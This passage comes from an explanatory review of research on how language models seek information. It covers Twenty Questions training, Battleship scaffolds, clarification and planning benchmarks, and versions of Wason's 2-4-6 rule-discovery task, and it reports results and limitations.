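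Running BED-LLM's full calculation at every turn is slow. Hartmann and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train a model to ask good questions directly, a method they call ASIG. The model plays from various points in a game and receives two kinds of reward:

- The first is the expected information gain of its question, calculated as in BED-LLM from the model's own answer probabilities.
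- The second depends on the outcome. A correct guess earns 5 points, and every other question costs 1. The score covers the current question and the next two.

At first the model rarely made a specific guess, so the first half of training used only the outcome reward. The researchers trained on 1,000 targets in 20 categories, such as fruits and monuments, and tested on animals and plants, which were not among the training categories. The success rates were as follows.

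| Model | Category | Before training | After ASIG | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Animals | 7.6% | 21.0% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plants | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Animals | 35.0% | 39.2% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Plants | 11.8% | 13.6% | 21.0% |

The 7-billion-parameter model more than doubled its success in both categories, while the larger model improved much less. The trained models played as quickly as the untrained ones, but BED-LLM took 25 to 36 times as long. BED-LLM scored far lower than Choudhury and colleagues reported, partly because the models are different and partly because the scoring is stricter. Here the model had to name the target within its 20 questions, whereas Choudhury and colleagues also counted a correct best guess extracted at the end.

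One game, in which the target was a honey bee, shows the kind of mistake that training can remove. The untrained 14-billion-parameter model learned that the animal lived on land, was a herbivore and lived in groups. It then went through deer, pigs, sheep, rodents, horses, elephants, camels and more until its questions ran out, and never checked whether the animal was a mammal. This is premature closure, since the model had settled on mammals without any evidence. The trained model asked about mammals first and found the honey bee in 11 questions.

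But some of the improvement may come from a greater willingness to guess. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model named specific objects much more often and earlier in the game. Kriz and colleagues repeated the training on Gemma-4-E4B with the information reward alone, and the model improved only when they also let it reason during the game. They used a different base model, so this doesn't prove that the outcome reward produced the original gain. Hartmann and colleagues list separating the two rewards as future work.

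Kriz and colleagues changed two things in their own method. They trained the reasoning the model writes before each question as well as the question itself. They also calculated the reward from a fixed list of 200 animals and answer probabilities from GPT-5, rather than from the model's own beliefs. After training only on animals, Gemma-4-E4B also solved more games about plants, celebrities and countries. A version trained without the reasoning improved on celebrities and countries but got worse on plants.

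Training on a fixed list can make a model do worse on things outside that list. When the researchers trained a model on a list containing only mammals, "Is it a mammal?" earned almost no reward, because the answer was yes for every animal on the list. In tests on other animals, that model did worse than the untrained one. It also did worse on mammals than a model trained on animals of all kinds.

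They also rewarded some models for the information gained over two questions instead of one. These models did far better at identifying diseases in a simulated task where an uninformative first query made later ones useful. In Twenty Questions itself, looking ahead helped only a little.

### How far the training transfers

Both groups also tested their models on MediQ, a benchmark in which a model questions a simulated patient before someone answers a multiple-choice medical question. Hartmann and colleagues used no medical examples in training. Their 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6%, and it gave fewer overconfident wrong answers. The 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy stayed at about 54%, and it became slightly more overconfident.

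Kriz and colleagues trained a model on Twenty Questions games about diseases. In MediQ, GPT-5 then gave the final answer based on the questions this model had asked. It was right in 94.7% of 95 skin cases, compared with 90.5% when the untrained model asked the questions. In 92 cases from other specialties, including ones that the training had not covered, accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.2%. These gains are only four and five more correct answers, respectively. MediQ is also a crude test of questioning, because Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* that a model with 30 billion parameters could answer 60% to 70% of MediQ cases correctly from the initial information alone.

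Transfer was still better here than in the imitation experiments, where a small model that had learned two of the circuit, film and word games showed no improvement on the third. Reinforcement learning may explain the difference, but the new tasks here were also more similar to the training tasks. Moving from animals to plants leaves the game unchanged, and questioning a patient about an unknown disease is much closer to Twenty Questions than the circuit game is to recommending films. Hartmann and colleagues also trained on 20 categories, which provide more variety than two games. Nobody has trained one model by imitation and another by reinforcement learning on the same games and compared how well each transfers.

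Writing things down helped in both sets of experiments. The imitators did best in the film and word games when they learned to write out their beliefs before each move, and Kriz and colleagues got consistent transfer only when they trained the reasoning before each question. A model that has learned to list and compare the possibilities can do the same with new objects, but it may have little to carry over if it has learned only which questions to ask about animals.

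### Knowing that something is missing

In all these games, the model is told to ask questions. In ordinary use, a model must also notice that it lacks information, work out what it needs and decide when it has enough. Huang and colleagues built MT-InfoSeek, a set of 5,251 problems, to test these abilities separately. In the logic problems, the model gets rules and a few facts about a person called Alice. Suppose Alice is adorable exactly when she is calm, light and talkative, and the model knows only that she is calm. To find out whether she is adorable, it may need to ask both whether she is light and whether she is talkative.

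Models almost always detected when a problem was incomplete, treating it as complete only 0.6% of the time, but they were much worse at counting the missing facts. GPT-5 gave the right number for 94% of problems missing one fact, 50% of those missing two and 26% of those missing three. When two facts were missing, the models' counts were too low about four times as often as too high.

The models could know how many facts were missing without knowing which ones to request. When the researchers told GPT-5 that three facts were missing and had it name all three at once, it was right 17% of the time. When it could ask for one fact at a time and see each answer, it collected enough information in 96% of such problems, using 4.7 questions on average. It had room for a few wasted questions, and each answer helped it choose the next question. Across models, a poor first question did little harm if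 the second was useful.

The models' written reasoning shows the same distinction. Models succeeded more often when their early reasoning named the particular facts that mattered, while general remarks that more information was needed had almost no connection with success.

Some newer models stopped too soon. With three facts missing, Gemini 3.1 Pro collected enough information before answering in only 38% of the logic problems, although the prompt included a warning that the initial facts were insufficient. It still answered 70% correctly, because a guess at a true-or-false question is often right. Counting only correct answers would have hidden most of this early stopping. The ranking of the models reversed on problems about gene networks, where, with four values missing, Gemini 3.1 Pro collected enough information 91% of the time and GPT-5 only 63%. Whether a model stops early therefore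 depends on the problem as well as the model.

Huang and colleagues also had models play Twenty Questions without a scaffold. GPT-5 identified 54% of a set of common targets (animals, places, foods and objects) and 42% of a more varied set. Gemini 3 Flash identified 48% and 33%, and the small open model gpt-oss-20B only 17% and 11%. When a weaker model replaced GPT-5 mini as the answerer, GPT-5's score on the common targets fell to 40%. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and current leading models may do better, but these scores show that a reasoning model does not automatically play the game well.

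Poor questions were only part of the reason. The researchers gave completed dialogues to several models and asked each to name the target. Some models identified it much more reliably than others from the same questions and answers, so the weaker ones were also failing to use information already in the dialogue.

The questions got worse as the game went on. Early questions removed most of the possibilities, but later ones often failed to separate the similar objects that remained. *AFFORDANCE20Q* (2026) reports an even sharper decline in a game where models ask about an object's physical properties to work out what it can do. The information gained per question collapsed after the fifth turn, and asking more questions did not raise the success rate. One plausible explanation is that opening questions, such as whether the target is alive, suit almost every game, so a model can reproduce them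 from text it has read. Later questions have to fit the particular objects that are left, so the model needs an accurate list of those objects.

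## Battleship: when to ask and when to act

A player of Twenty Questions acts only once, by naming the target, but a Battleship player has to decide on every turn whether to ask another question or take a shot. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) used a two-player version of Battleship to test how well language models ask questions, use the answers, and judge when to act.

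### The game and its players

Four ships, each two to five squares long, are hidden on an eight-by-eight grid. The Captain starts with a blank grid. On each turn, the Captain either shoots at a square, which reveals whether a ship is there, or asks the Spotter a yes-or-no question. The Spotter can see all the ships. The Captain has separate limits of 40 shots and 15 questions, and the two win together if they sink every ship.

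Forty-two people played 126 games in pairs, taking turns as Captain. They earned a bonus of 20 cents for each hit and lost 10 cents of it for each miss. The researchers measured each Captain's performance with a targeting score:

targeting score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of shots that hit a ship, and recall is the share of ship squares the Captain found. A Captain who hits all 14 ship squares in 28 shots has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and a score of 0.67. Humans scored 0.615 on average.

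*Loose LIPS Sink Ships* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same group, gave GPT-4 partly revealed boards and had it write one question about each. Only 59% of its questions could provide any information, compared with 97% of those that people wrote for the same boards. When software drew ten questions from GPT-4 and kept the most informative, the selected questions were more informative on average than people's. But nobody had to use the answers to choose shots, so the experiment could not show whether better questions lead to better play.

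### Why no question yields more than 0.531 bits

Spotters make mistakes. People answered 92.5% of questions correctly, and GPT-5, which played the Spotter for all the models, was about as reliable. The researchers' calculations therefore assume that 10% of answers are wrong. With that error rate, the formula for expected information gain used in Twenty Questions becomes:

EIG = H(0.1 + 0.8p) − H(0.1)

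Here p is the probability that the true answer is yes, and H(x) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability x. The Captain hears "yes" after 90% of true yeses and 10% of true noes, so the chance of hearing "yes" is 0.1 + 0.8p.

The first term reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is 1/2. The second term is always 0.469 bits, since even someone who knew the board could not predict the Spotter's mistakes. The best question therefore gains 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. If p is 1/8, the gain falls to 0.253 bits.

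There are about 2³⁰ possible boards, or 30 bits of uncertainty if all are equally likely. Fifteen perfect questions would provide at most 8 bits, so the Captain has to find most of the ships' positions by shooting.

### Choosing between a question and a shot

Grand and colleagues built software that represents the Captain's belief as a large sample of boards consistent with the squares revealed so far. After each answer, it multiplies the weight of every board that agrees with the answer by 0.9 and the weight of every other board by 0.1. It can take over three of the model's choices:

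- **Question choice.** The model proposes up to ten questions and translates each into a short program. The software runs the programs on the sampled boards and asks the question with the highest expected information gain.
- **Shot choice.** The software shoots at the square most likely to contain a ship.
- **Ask or shoot.** The software compares the best shot available now with the best shot it expects to have after the answer.

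The third choice follows this rule, in which the factor of 0.95 slightly favors acting sooner:

ask if 0.95 × (expected chance of a hit after the answer) > chance of a hit now

Suppose the last square of a ship is equally likely to be A or B, and no other square is a better target. A shot now has a 0.5 chance of hitting. If the Captain first asks whether the ship is at A, a shot at the square the answer favors has a 0.9 chance of hitting. The Captain asks because 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, which is more than 0.5.

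Suppose the answer is yes. The Captain could ask again in case the Spotter made a mistake. If mistakes are independent, a second answer would still provide 0.21 bits of information. But after a second "yes", A would still be the better target, and after a "no", A and B would be equally likely again, so shooting at B would never be better than shooting at A. The second question therefore can't improve the next shot, and under the rule the Captain shoots. Like greedy choice, the rule takes only the next step into account. It also considers only the question that offers the most bits, which may not be the one that would most improve the shot.

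### Better questions, almost the same score

The researchers tested three models on the boards people had played, with 54 games for each setup. Llama-4-Scout is fairly small, GPT-4o is large, and only GPT-5 is a reasoning model. The table gives their targeting scores.

| Choices made by the software | Llama-4-Scout | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.367 | 0.450 | 0.716 |
| Questions | 0.393 | 0.471 | 0.698 |
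| Shots | 0.685 | 0.727 | 0.708 |
| Questions and shots | 0.741 | 0.753 | 0.722 |
| Questions, shots, and when to ask | 0.764 | 0.782 | not tested |

On its own, Llama-4-Scout wasted 18.5% of its questions on redundant ones, which could provide no new information. Question choice cut this share to 0.2% and nearly doubled the average information gain, from 0.242 to 0.469 bits, but raised the model's score by only 0.026. Shot choice raised the score by 0.318, even though the model still asked its own poor questions.

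A simple program that asked no questions and always shot at the most likely square scored 0.614. Llama-4-Scout asked almost 15 questions a game and did much worse. Its questions had some value, since they raised the program's score from 0.614 to 0.685 when the program chose the shots. Better questions raised it to 0.741. Llama-4-Scout therefore failed mainly in using the answers, a weakness that Huang and colleagues also found in Twenty Questions.

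This result doesn't show exactly what went wrong between the answer and the shot, because the software both updates the belief and picks the square. Llama-4-Scout may have estimated the ships' locations incorrectly, or it may have estimated them correctly and shot elsewhere, as Gemma 2 did when it calculated the right scores in a bandit problem but did not use them to choose.

The models' performance as Spotters suggests misjudgment. Llama-4-Scout answered only 62% of people's questions correctly and GPT-4o only 68%, even though both could see the whole board. When they reasoned and then wrote a short program to work out the answer, they got 78% and 89% right, respectively. A model that often misreads a visible board will probably also make mistakes about hidden squares.

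The ask-or-shoot rule raised the scores only slightly, by 0.023 and 0.029. Without it, Llama-4-Scout tended to ask all its questions at the start, before any shots had shown what to ask about. The rule spread the questions through the game. Its effect may have been small because there is no penalty for asking questions, up to the limit of 15, so the Captain loses little by asking too many.

With all three additions, Llama-4-Scout needed fewer shots than people in 82% of matched games, up from 8%. It beat GPT-5 in 67%, up from 0%. Its 54 games cost $1.44 in model fees, compared with $144 for GPT-5.

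### GPT-5 and the human players

GPT-5 played well without help, needing 22.8 shots a game compared with 28.3 for people. Both asked about eight questions. Only 0.2% of GPT-5's questions were redundant, and they gained 0.470 bits on average. Letting the software choose the questions raised this to 0.499 bits, but letting it choose questions or shots did not significantly improve GPT-5's score. Grand and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 may already do something similar in its reasoning. They didn't test the ask-or-shoot rule on GPT-5 because of the cost. The two weaker models outscored GPT-5 when they had all three additions, so its play was not optimal.

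GPT-5 also began with next-token prediction, so such pretraining does not always cause the failures seen in Llama-4-Scout. GPT-4o's low score suggests that size alone was not enough and that training for reasoning helped. But GPT-4o and GPT-5 differ in many other ways, and the experiment did not isolate the effect of reasoning.

People also played suboptimally. Their questions gained 0.351 bits on average, about two thirds of the maximum, and they left almost half of their allotted questions unused. Their average score was almost the same as that of the program that asked no questions. Pairs who asked more questions generally scored higher. Valerio Pepe, one of the researchers, says in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI agents to ask better questions by playing “Battleship”* (2026) that GPT-5 can beat an average player but expert players are still hard for any model to beat.

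In its modest form, the argument from the objective implies that a model that perfectly predicted these players would ask questions only about as informative as theirs. GPT-5's questions were clearly better than the human average. This fits the claim that a model must be scored on its results to surpass the people it learned from, since training for reasoning usually includes such scoring. But it isn't strong evidence, because GPT-5 may also have learned from better questioners than these 42 people.

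### Where the possible boards come from

The software depends on a hand-written simulator that generates boards consistent with what the Captain knows. The rules of Battleship make such a simulator fairly easy to write, but most real inquiries have no equivalent. In Scientific American's *Scientists make AI play Battleship to help it do science better*, the chemistry researcher Yuanqi Du, who was not involved in the study, calls understanding the whole space of hypotheses "the hardest part". BED-LLM had the language model supply the hypotheses, which avoids the need for a simulator but makes the result depend on which hypotheses the model generates. Grand and colleagues suggest learning the simulator instead.

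They repeated the experiment with the game Guess Who?, where the possibilities are a list. The player sees 100 characters with traits such as hair color and glasses, asks eight yes-or-no questions and makes one guess. The player always uses all eight questions, so this game does not test when to stop asking. The table shows the share of 60 games that each model won.

| Choices made by the software | Llama-4-Scout | GPT-4o |
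|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 62% |
| Questions | 45% | 73% |
| Final guess | 55% | 67% |
| Questions and final guess | 72% | 90% |

Better questions helped both models here even when the models made their own guesses, and they helped GPT-4o more than better guesses did. A likely reason is that checking a list of characters against eight answers is much easier than working out where four ships could fit, so the models could make better use of the answers. Whether a model fails mainly at asking questions or at using the answers therefore depends partly on the problem.

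Another option is to train the model to choose good questions instead of adding software that chooses them. *ECHO* (Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy, 2026) does this with a game in which a model asks about the properties of a secret number, such as whether it is even. Reinforcement learning rewarded each question mainly for the share of the remaining numbers that its answer ruled out. After training, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters solved the game about as often as leading commercial models. It also learned much faster than a model that received a single score for the whole game, because a single score gives every question in a successful game the same credit, even the useless ones. The trained model can choose questions without extra software, but the training still requires an exact list of the possible numbers.

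### When questions cost the user time

An assistant that asks too many questions wastes the user's time. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar ask-or-act comparison to ambiguous requests. Its scaffold has the model list what the user might mean, simulate the user's answer to a possible question under each meaning, and estimate how good its response would be after that answer. The model asks only if the expected benefit outweighs the burden of the question and answer. It also chooses which question to ask by expected benefit, whereas the Battleship software chooses by expected information, measured in bits.

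With GPT-5.4-mini, two other versions designed to reduce uncertainty answered about as accurately but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In simulated household tasks, the value-based method with a few examples satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's hidden preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

Reasoning alone did not have the same effect. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of reasoning models, the models generally asked for less clarification, and their answers did not consistently improve. They seemed to use the extra reasoning to compose an answer rather than to check whether they had understood the request. This limits what we can conclude from GPT-5's success at Battleship, where the rules make it obvious that something is hidden and prompt the player to ask about it.

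### Facts that change the plan

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models ask about what matters for a practical decision. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles, assigning nurses and scheduling aircraft landings. The model receives a short request and incomplete or outdated records. A user, played by a person or a program, knows the missing facts but answers only specific questions, so "any other constraints?" gets no useful reply. The model can use a solver, a program that finds the best plan for a fully stated problem.

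The researchers also used a solver to calculate how much each missing fact matters. A plan's loss is 1 if the plan is impossible to carry out. Otherwise it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. The regret of a fact is then:

regret = smallest, over all plans, of the larger of (loss if the fact holds, loss if it does not)

Suppose the shortest set of routes covers 100 km and brings vehicle 1 back at 11:00, while the shortest set that brings it back by 10:00 covers 120 km. The model has no information about whether vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00. If it chooses the 100 km plan and there is a deadline, the plan fails and the loss is 1. If it chooses the 120 km plan and there is no deadline, the loss is 0.2. The safer choice without asking is therefore the 120 km plan, with a regret of 0.2. Unlike the value of information defined earlier, which is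 an average over the possible answers, regret depends only on the worse case, so calculating it requires no probabilities.

Many of the facts that matter have a "twin", a fact that sounds just as important but has a regret of zero. In one task, vehicle 1's deadline changes the best plan, but a similar deadline for vehicle 2 does not. The best decision can stay the same even when a fact affects the profit. In a candy-making task, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best recipe. A model that works out which facts could change its plan should ask about those facts more often than about their twins.

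### A simulated user that behaves more like people

The user's behavior affects how much a model needs to ask. Nineteen people played the user in 79 sessions with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the planner. When the planner proposed a plan that would not work, people rejected the plan or gave a hint without stating the fact that would fix it in 43% of their replies. An ordinary language model playing the user left out the fact in only 7% of such replies, which made it easier for the planner to correct its mistakes without asking.

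Tang and colleagues therefore built a simulated user that replies in three steps. A program first chooses the type of response, such as a rejection or a hint, at rates taken from the human sessions. A language model then selects the facts that the planner's message asks about. A second call to that model writes the reply, using real replies from other tasks as style examples.

This simulated user withheld the fact after 48% of bad plans. Across 11 measures of reply style and content, it differed from people about half as much, on average, as the ordinary simulated user did. That comparison included some of the sessions used to set its behavior, so it may imitate new people less well. The human participants were not experts in the planning tasks and relied on written notes.

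### Models that plan well but ask about the wrong things

The main test used this simulated user and four recent models. Three are "Flash" versions, generally built for speed and low cost, so stronger models may do better. The table shows what each model had learned before its first plan and how good that plan was.

| Model | Facts that matter | Twins | Average loss after asking | Average loss when told everything |
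|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52% | 41% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39% | 32% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 38% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 3% | 0% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

GLM-5.3 Flash hardly asked anything. The other three models learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins. Each model's margins of error for the two shares overlap, so the evidence that the models preferred useful facts is weak. Even GPT-6.1 Sol's first plan was impossible to carry out in 58% of tasks.

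On the 17 large tasks where the solver could prove which plan was best, the preference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the twins. It was clearly willing to ask, averaging about 11 questions per task, but it had trouble choosing what to ask. The large tasks were also harder to plan, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a loss of 0.59 on them even when told everything.

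Counting only the final result would have hidden much of this. After the user rejected a plan, the model could revise it up to twice, and average losses fell to between 0.42 and 0.62. GLM-5.3 Flash's average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 while it asked fewer than one question per task. A rejection shows that something is wrong, so a model can improve its plan by trial and error without asking a good question.

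Llama-4-Scout got little benefit from better questions in Battleship because it could not turn the answers into good shots. The main fault of the models in Ask2Decide was that they often failed to ask for the facts they needed, though they could usually make a good plan once they had them. They also had to think of ways in which the records might be wrong and work out which of these would change the plan, whereas the rules of Battleship define every possible board.

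One possible explanation, based on the argument from the data, is that textbook planning problems normally state every constraint and so give a model little practice at looking for missing ones. Tang and colleagues didn't test this or any other effect of training. They suggest having the solver rank possible questions by regret, much as the Battleship software ranked questions by information gain, but haven't tried it yet.

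## Finding hidden rules by experiment

A scientist studying an unexplained effect can't ask anyone for the answer, so they have to run experiments and work out the rule from the results. Psychologists have studied this kind of inquiry for decades with simple games, and researchers now give similar games to language models.

### The 2-4-6 task

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the best-known of these games in 1960. The player sees the numbers 2-4-6 and learns that they fit a hidden rule. The player then proposes other sets of three numbers, called triples, and the experimenter says whether each one fits. The player can announce a rule at any time and may continue after a wrong announcement.

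Suppose a player immediately thinks of "even numbers going up by two" and tests only triples that fit this idea.

| Test | Does it fit the player's idea? | Does it fit the hidden rule? |
|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12 | Yes | Yes |
| 20-22-24 | Yes | Yes |
| 100-102-104 | Yes | Yes |

After three successes, the player confidently announces the rule and is wrong. The hidden rule is any three numbers in increasing order. Every triple that fits the player's idea also fits the hidden rule, so the player could have kept testing such triples forever without finding the mistake. Testing 1-2-3 would have exposed it, because the player would have expected a "no" and the experimenter would have said "yes".

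Expected information gain measures how much a test reduces the player's uncertainty about the rule, on average. Suppose the player considers three rules equally likely: even numbers going up by two, any numbers going up by two, and any increasing numbers. The sequence 8-10-12 fits all three, so testing it gains nothing. Testing 1-2-3, which fits only the last rule, gains 0.92 bits.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that six of Wason's 29 participants announced the correct rule at their first attempt, and 21 found it eventually. Wason asked participants to write down their reason for each test, then counted the tests that contradicted their current idea and those that agreed with it. Those who were right the first time made 1.79 contradicting tests for every agreeing one, while the others made 0.24. The tendency to look for evidence that supports one's belief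 is called confirmation bias. In this game it leads to premature closure, which is also a common worry in medical diagnosis.

### When confirming tests are sensible

In 1987, Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha objected that testing cases that fit one's idea is not necessarily a mistake. They called this positive testing, as opposed to negative testing, in which the player tries cases the idea excludes. How the player's idea relates to the true rule determines which kind of test can reveal an error.

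| Player's idea | True rule | Test that can expose the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Even numbers going up by two | Increasing numbers | Only a negative test, such as 1-2-3 |
| Increasing numbers | Even numbers going up by two | Only a positive test, such as 1-5-9 |
| Three even numbers | Increasing numbers | Either a positive test, such as 6-4-2, or a negative one, such as 1-2-3 |

When the player's idea and the true rule each cover only a few cases, positive testing is often much better. Suppose there are 1,000 possible triples, of which ten fit the idea, ten fit the rule and five fit both. A randomly chosen positive test has a 5 in 10 chance of exposing the mistake, compared with 5 in 990, or about 0.5%, for a randomly chosen negative test. Similarly, a doctor who suspects a rare disease usually learns more by testing for that disease than by testing patients who show no sign of it.

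This habit is normally sensible, but it fails in Wason's task. About one random triple in six is in increasing order, so the hidden rule is much broader than 2-4-6 suggests. A player who makes only positive tests may therefore be using a good general strategy in an unusual situation. The player's mistake is not considering a broader rule.

### Number rules for language models

Jhaveri and colleagues adapted Wason's task for eleven language model setups, five without extended reasoning and six with it. Each setup played 80 games. A game began with a triple that fitted four different rules, one of which was the hidden rule. For example, in −9, 55, −71 all the numbers are odd, the middle one is the largest, the signs are mixed and at least one number is a multiple of 3. In each of 45 rounds, the model stated its current guess, proposed a triple and learned whether the triple fitted the hidden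 rule.

The researchers used Wason's measure of confirmation bias:

I:C ratio = tests that contradict the current guess / tests that agree with it

A ratio of 0.5 means one contradicting test for every two agreeing ones, and a lower ratio indicates more bias. Software classified each test by turning the guess into a short program and running it on the proposed triple.

They also tried two remedies that psychologists had developed for people. In Think-in-Opposites, the player picks a property of the last triple and proposes a triple with the opposite property, such as a decreasing triple after an increasing one. In Dual-Goal, the player looks for two rules at once, one for triples called DAX and one for triples called MED. DAX triples fit the original hidden rule and MED triples are all the others, so the task is logically the same. But a triple that would have earned a "no" now counts as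 an example of MED, which gives the player a reason to look for such triples.

The table shows the share of games in which the model found the rule, with the I:C ratio in brackets.

| Model | Plain instructions | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11% (0.25) | 16% (0.17) | 14% (0.34) |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 33% (0.50) | 36% (0.63) | 10% (0.46) |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 41% (0.14) | 61% (0.54) | 60% (0.77) |
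| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 50% (0.36) | 59% (0.37) | 58% (0.81) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 73% (0.66) | 78% (0.75) | 78% (0.77) |

With plain instructions, every setup made more agreeing tests than contradicting ones. Across all setups and prompts, higher ratios of contradicting to agreeing tests went with more success. The six reasoning setups' average success rose from 42% to 55% with Think-in-Opposites and to 57% with Dual-Goal. Without reasoning, Think-in-Opposites raised the average from 19% to 25%, but Dual-Goal lowered it to 13%. Keeping track of two rules may have been too much for models that had to answer immediately.

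Factors other than confirmation bias also limited the models' success. Qwen3-32B succeeded more often with reasoning turned on, even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. QwQ-32B did better with Think-in-Opposites, although its ratio hardly changed. Reasoning probably helped these models think of better rules or learn more from each answer.

The ratio is also an imperfect measure of bad testing because, as Klayman and Ha pointed out, a test that fits a guess can still disprove it. Suppose a model guesses "all odd" when the rule is "the middle number is the largest". If it tests 1-3-5, the test counts as confirming, but the answer "no" proves the guess wrong. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this objection but keep Wason's measure because their hidden rules are generally broad.

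Their definition of success is also generous, because a model succeeds if any of its guesses matches the hidden rule, even if it later abandons that guess. The results therefore show whether models can propose the right rule during an investigation, but not whether they can identify it as correct.

### Rules about words

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) is a version of the 2-4-6 task in which negative testing is clearly the right strategy. It uses words instead of numbers, partly because language models have probably read about the original task. In one game, the player sees "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis" and has to find the rule they satisfy. All three are vertebrates, but the rule is "animals". A player who guesses "vertebrates" and tests three more vertebrates will always get a positive answer. Testing three insects would show that the rule is broader.

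The researchers gave 12 models 100 such games, each with a limit of 20 turns. On each turn, the model either submitted a final answer or tested three items, stating its current hypothesis and why it had chosen those items. A wrong answer did not end the game. A second copy of the same model decided whether each set of items fitted the rule.

Reasoning models generally did better. GPT-5.2-Chat found the rule in 75% of games and GPT-OSS-120B in 68%. Among the models without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 did best at 41%, and the others scored between 33% and 35%. But two small reasoning models, GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, found the rule in only 12% and 21% of games, so reasoning alone was not enough to do well.

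Models that relied on positive tests usually failed. Positive tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without extended reasoning. Across the 12 models, the correlation between the share of positive tests and the success rate was −0.78.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also analyzed all 1,200 games together, allowing for differences between models. In their statistical model, going from no positive tests to only positive tests multiplies the odds of success by 0.016, which would cut a 75% chance of winning to about 5%. Mistakes by the copy that judged the items had no clear effect.

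They therefore call negative testing the main driver of success. This is plausible because a player whose idea is too narrow can't discover its mistake any other way, and the players' ideas were most often too narrow. However, the analysis compares games that models chose to play differently. A model may test negatively because it has already thought of a broader category, and that idea would help it win anyway. The remedies Jhaveri and colleagues tried are better evidence that the choice of tests matters, because the researchers themselves changed the instructions.

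Reasoning also had different effects on confirmation bias in the two studies. In the number games, turning on reasoning made the three Qwen3 models more likely to try to confirm their guesses, whereas in the word games the stronger reasoning models were the least likely to do so. The studies used mostly different models, and the word games were built to reward negative tests, so either difference could explain the results.

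### Whether the bias comes from predicting text

These failures don't by themselves show that next-token prediction is a defective training objective, because people share them. Most of Wason's participants also announced a wrong rule first, and nobody had trained them to predict text. Next-token prediction might still contribute, since a model trained to continue text plausibly might look for cases that agree with what it has already written.

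The comparison with people doesn't rule out next-token prediction as a cause either. If people tend to confirm their ideas, the modest form of the argument from the objective implies that a model trained to predict their writing will do the same. People and models may also both favor positive tests because those tests are usually informative, and both may adjust poorly when the situation changes.

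Qwen3-14B had an I:C ratio of 0.72 with reasoning off and 0.19 with it on, so its bias varied greatly even though its pretraining was the same. Prompts also changed the ratio. Pretraining may leave a model with some tendency, but it does not determine how the model will test its ideas.

Researchers could measure the effect of pretraining more directly by training similar models on records of people who test their ideas in different ways. If each model tested ideas as the people in its records did, the data would explain the difference. If all the models favored confirming tests, whatever records they were trained on, the training objective or the network's design would be a better explanation.

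### The blicket detector

Jhaveri and colleagues tried something close to the first half of that experiment. They fine-tuned models to behave as they did under the two remedies, but without the special instructions, and then tested them on a different problem, the blicket detector.

Psychologists invented a machine to study how people learn about causes. It lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. The player can put any combination of objects on the machine and has to find out which ones are blickets. In some versions one blicket is enough to light it, while in others it takes two at once.

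Suppose a player tries each of four objects alone and the machine never lights up. A player who assumes that one blicket is enough will conclude that there are none. But if the machine needs two, these tests can't show which objects are blickets. Putting all four objects on the machine distinguishes between these explanations. If it lights up, at least two are blickets, and the player can test pairs to find them.

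Final accuracy in this game doesn't show how efficiently a player explored. A player who tries all 15 combinations of four objects will see every result the machine can give, without needing any skill at choosing tests. An evaluator therefore has to count the player's tests as well as check the conclusion.

After the fine-tuning, the models showed less confirmation bias on the blicket problem and solved it more often. They also became better at correcting wrong solutions to mathematics problems. These results are more encouraging than the earlier experiment, in which a small model learned two of the circuit, film and word games but did no better on the third. One reason may be that trying something your idea excludes is useful in any search for a hidden rule, whereas knowing a good first query about a circuit does not help with recommending films.

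During fine-tuning, the models learned by imitating examples of better testing and did not need a reward for finding the rule. This supports the view that a model's confirmation bias depends heavily on the examples it has learned from.

### Games without instructions

The player knows what to look for in the number, word and blicket games, but not in the games described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation is a nonprofit that builds tests for AI. In its earlier ARC-AGI tests, models saw a few examples of how one colored grid turns into another and had to apply the same change to a new grid. In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of colored squares, has up to five keys and an undo button, and can click on squares, but isn't told what the keys do or how to win.

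Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, as well as games that resembled existing ones. They ran programs that pressed keys at random for up to a million steps to check that nobody could pass the later levels by luck.

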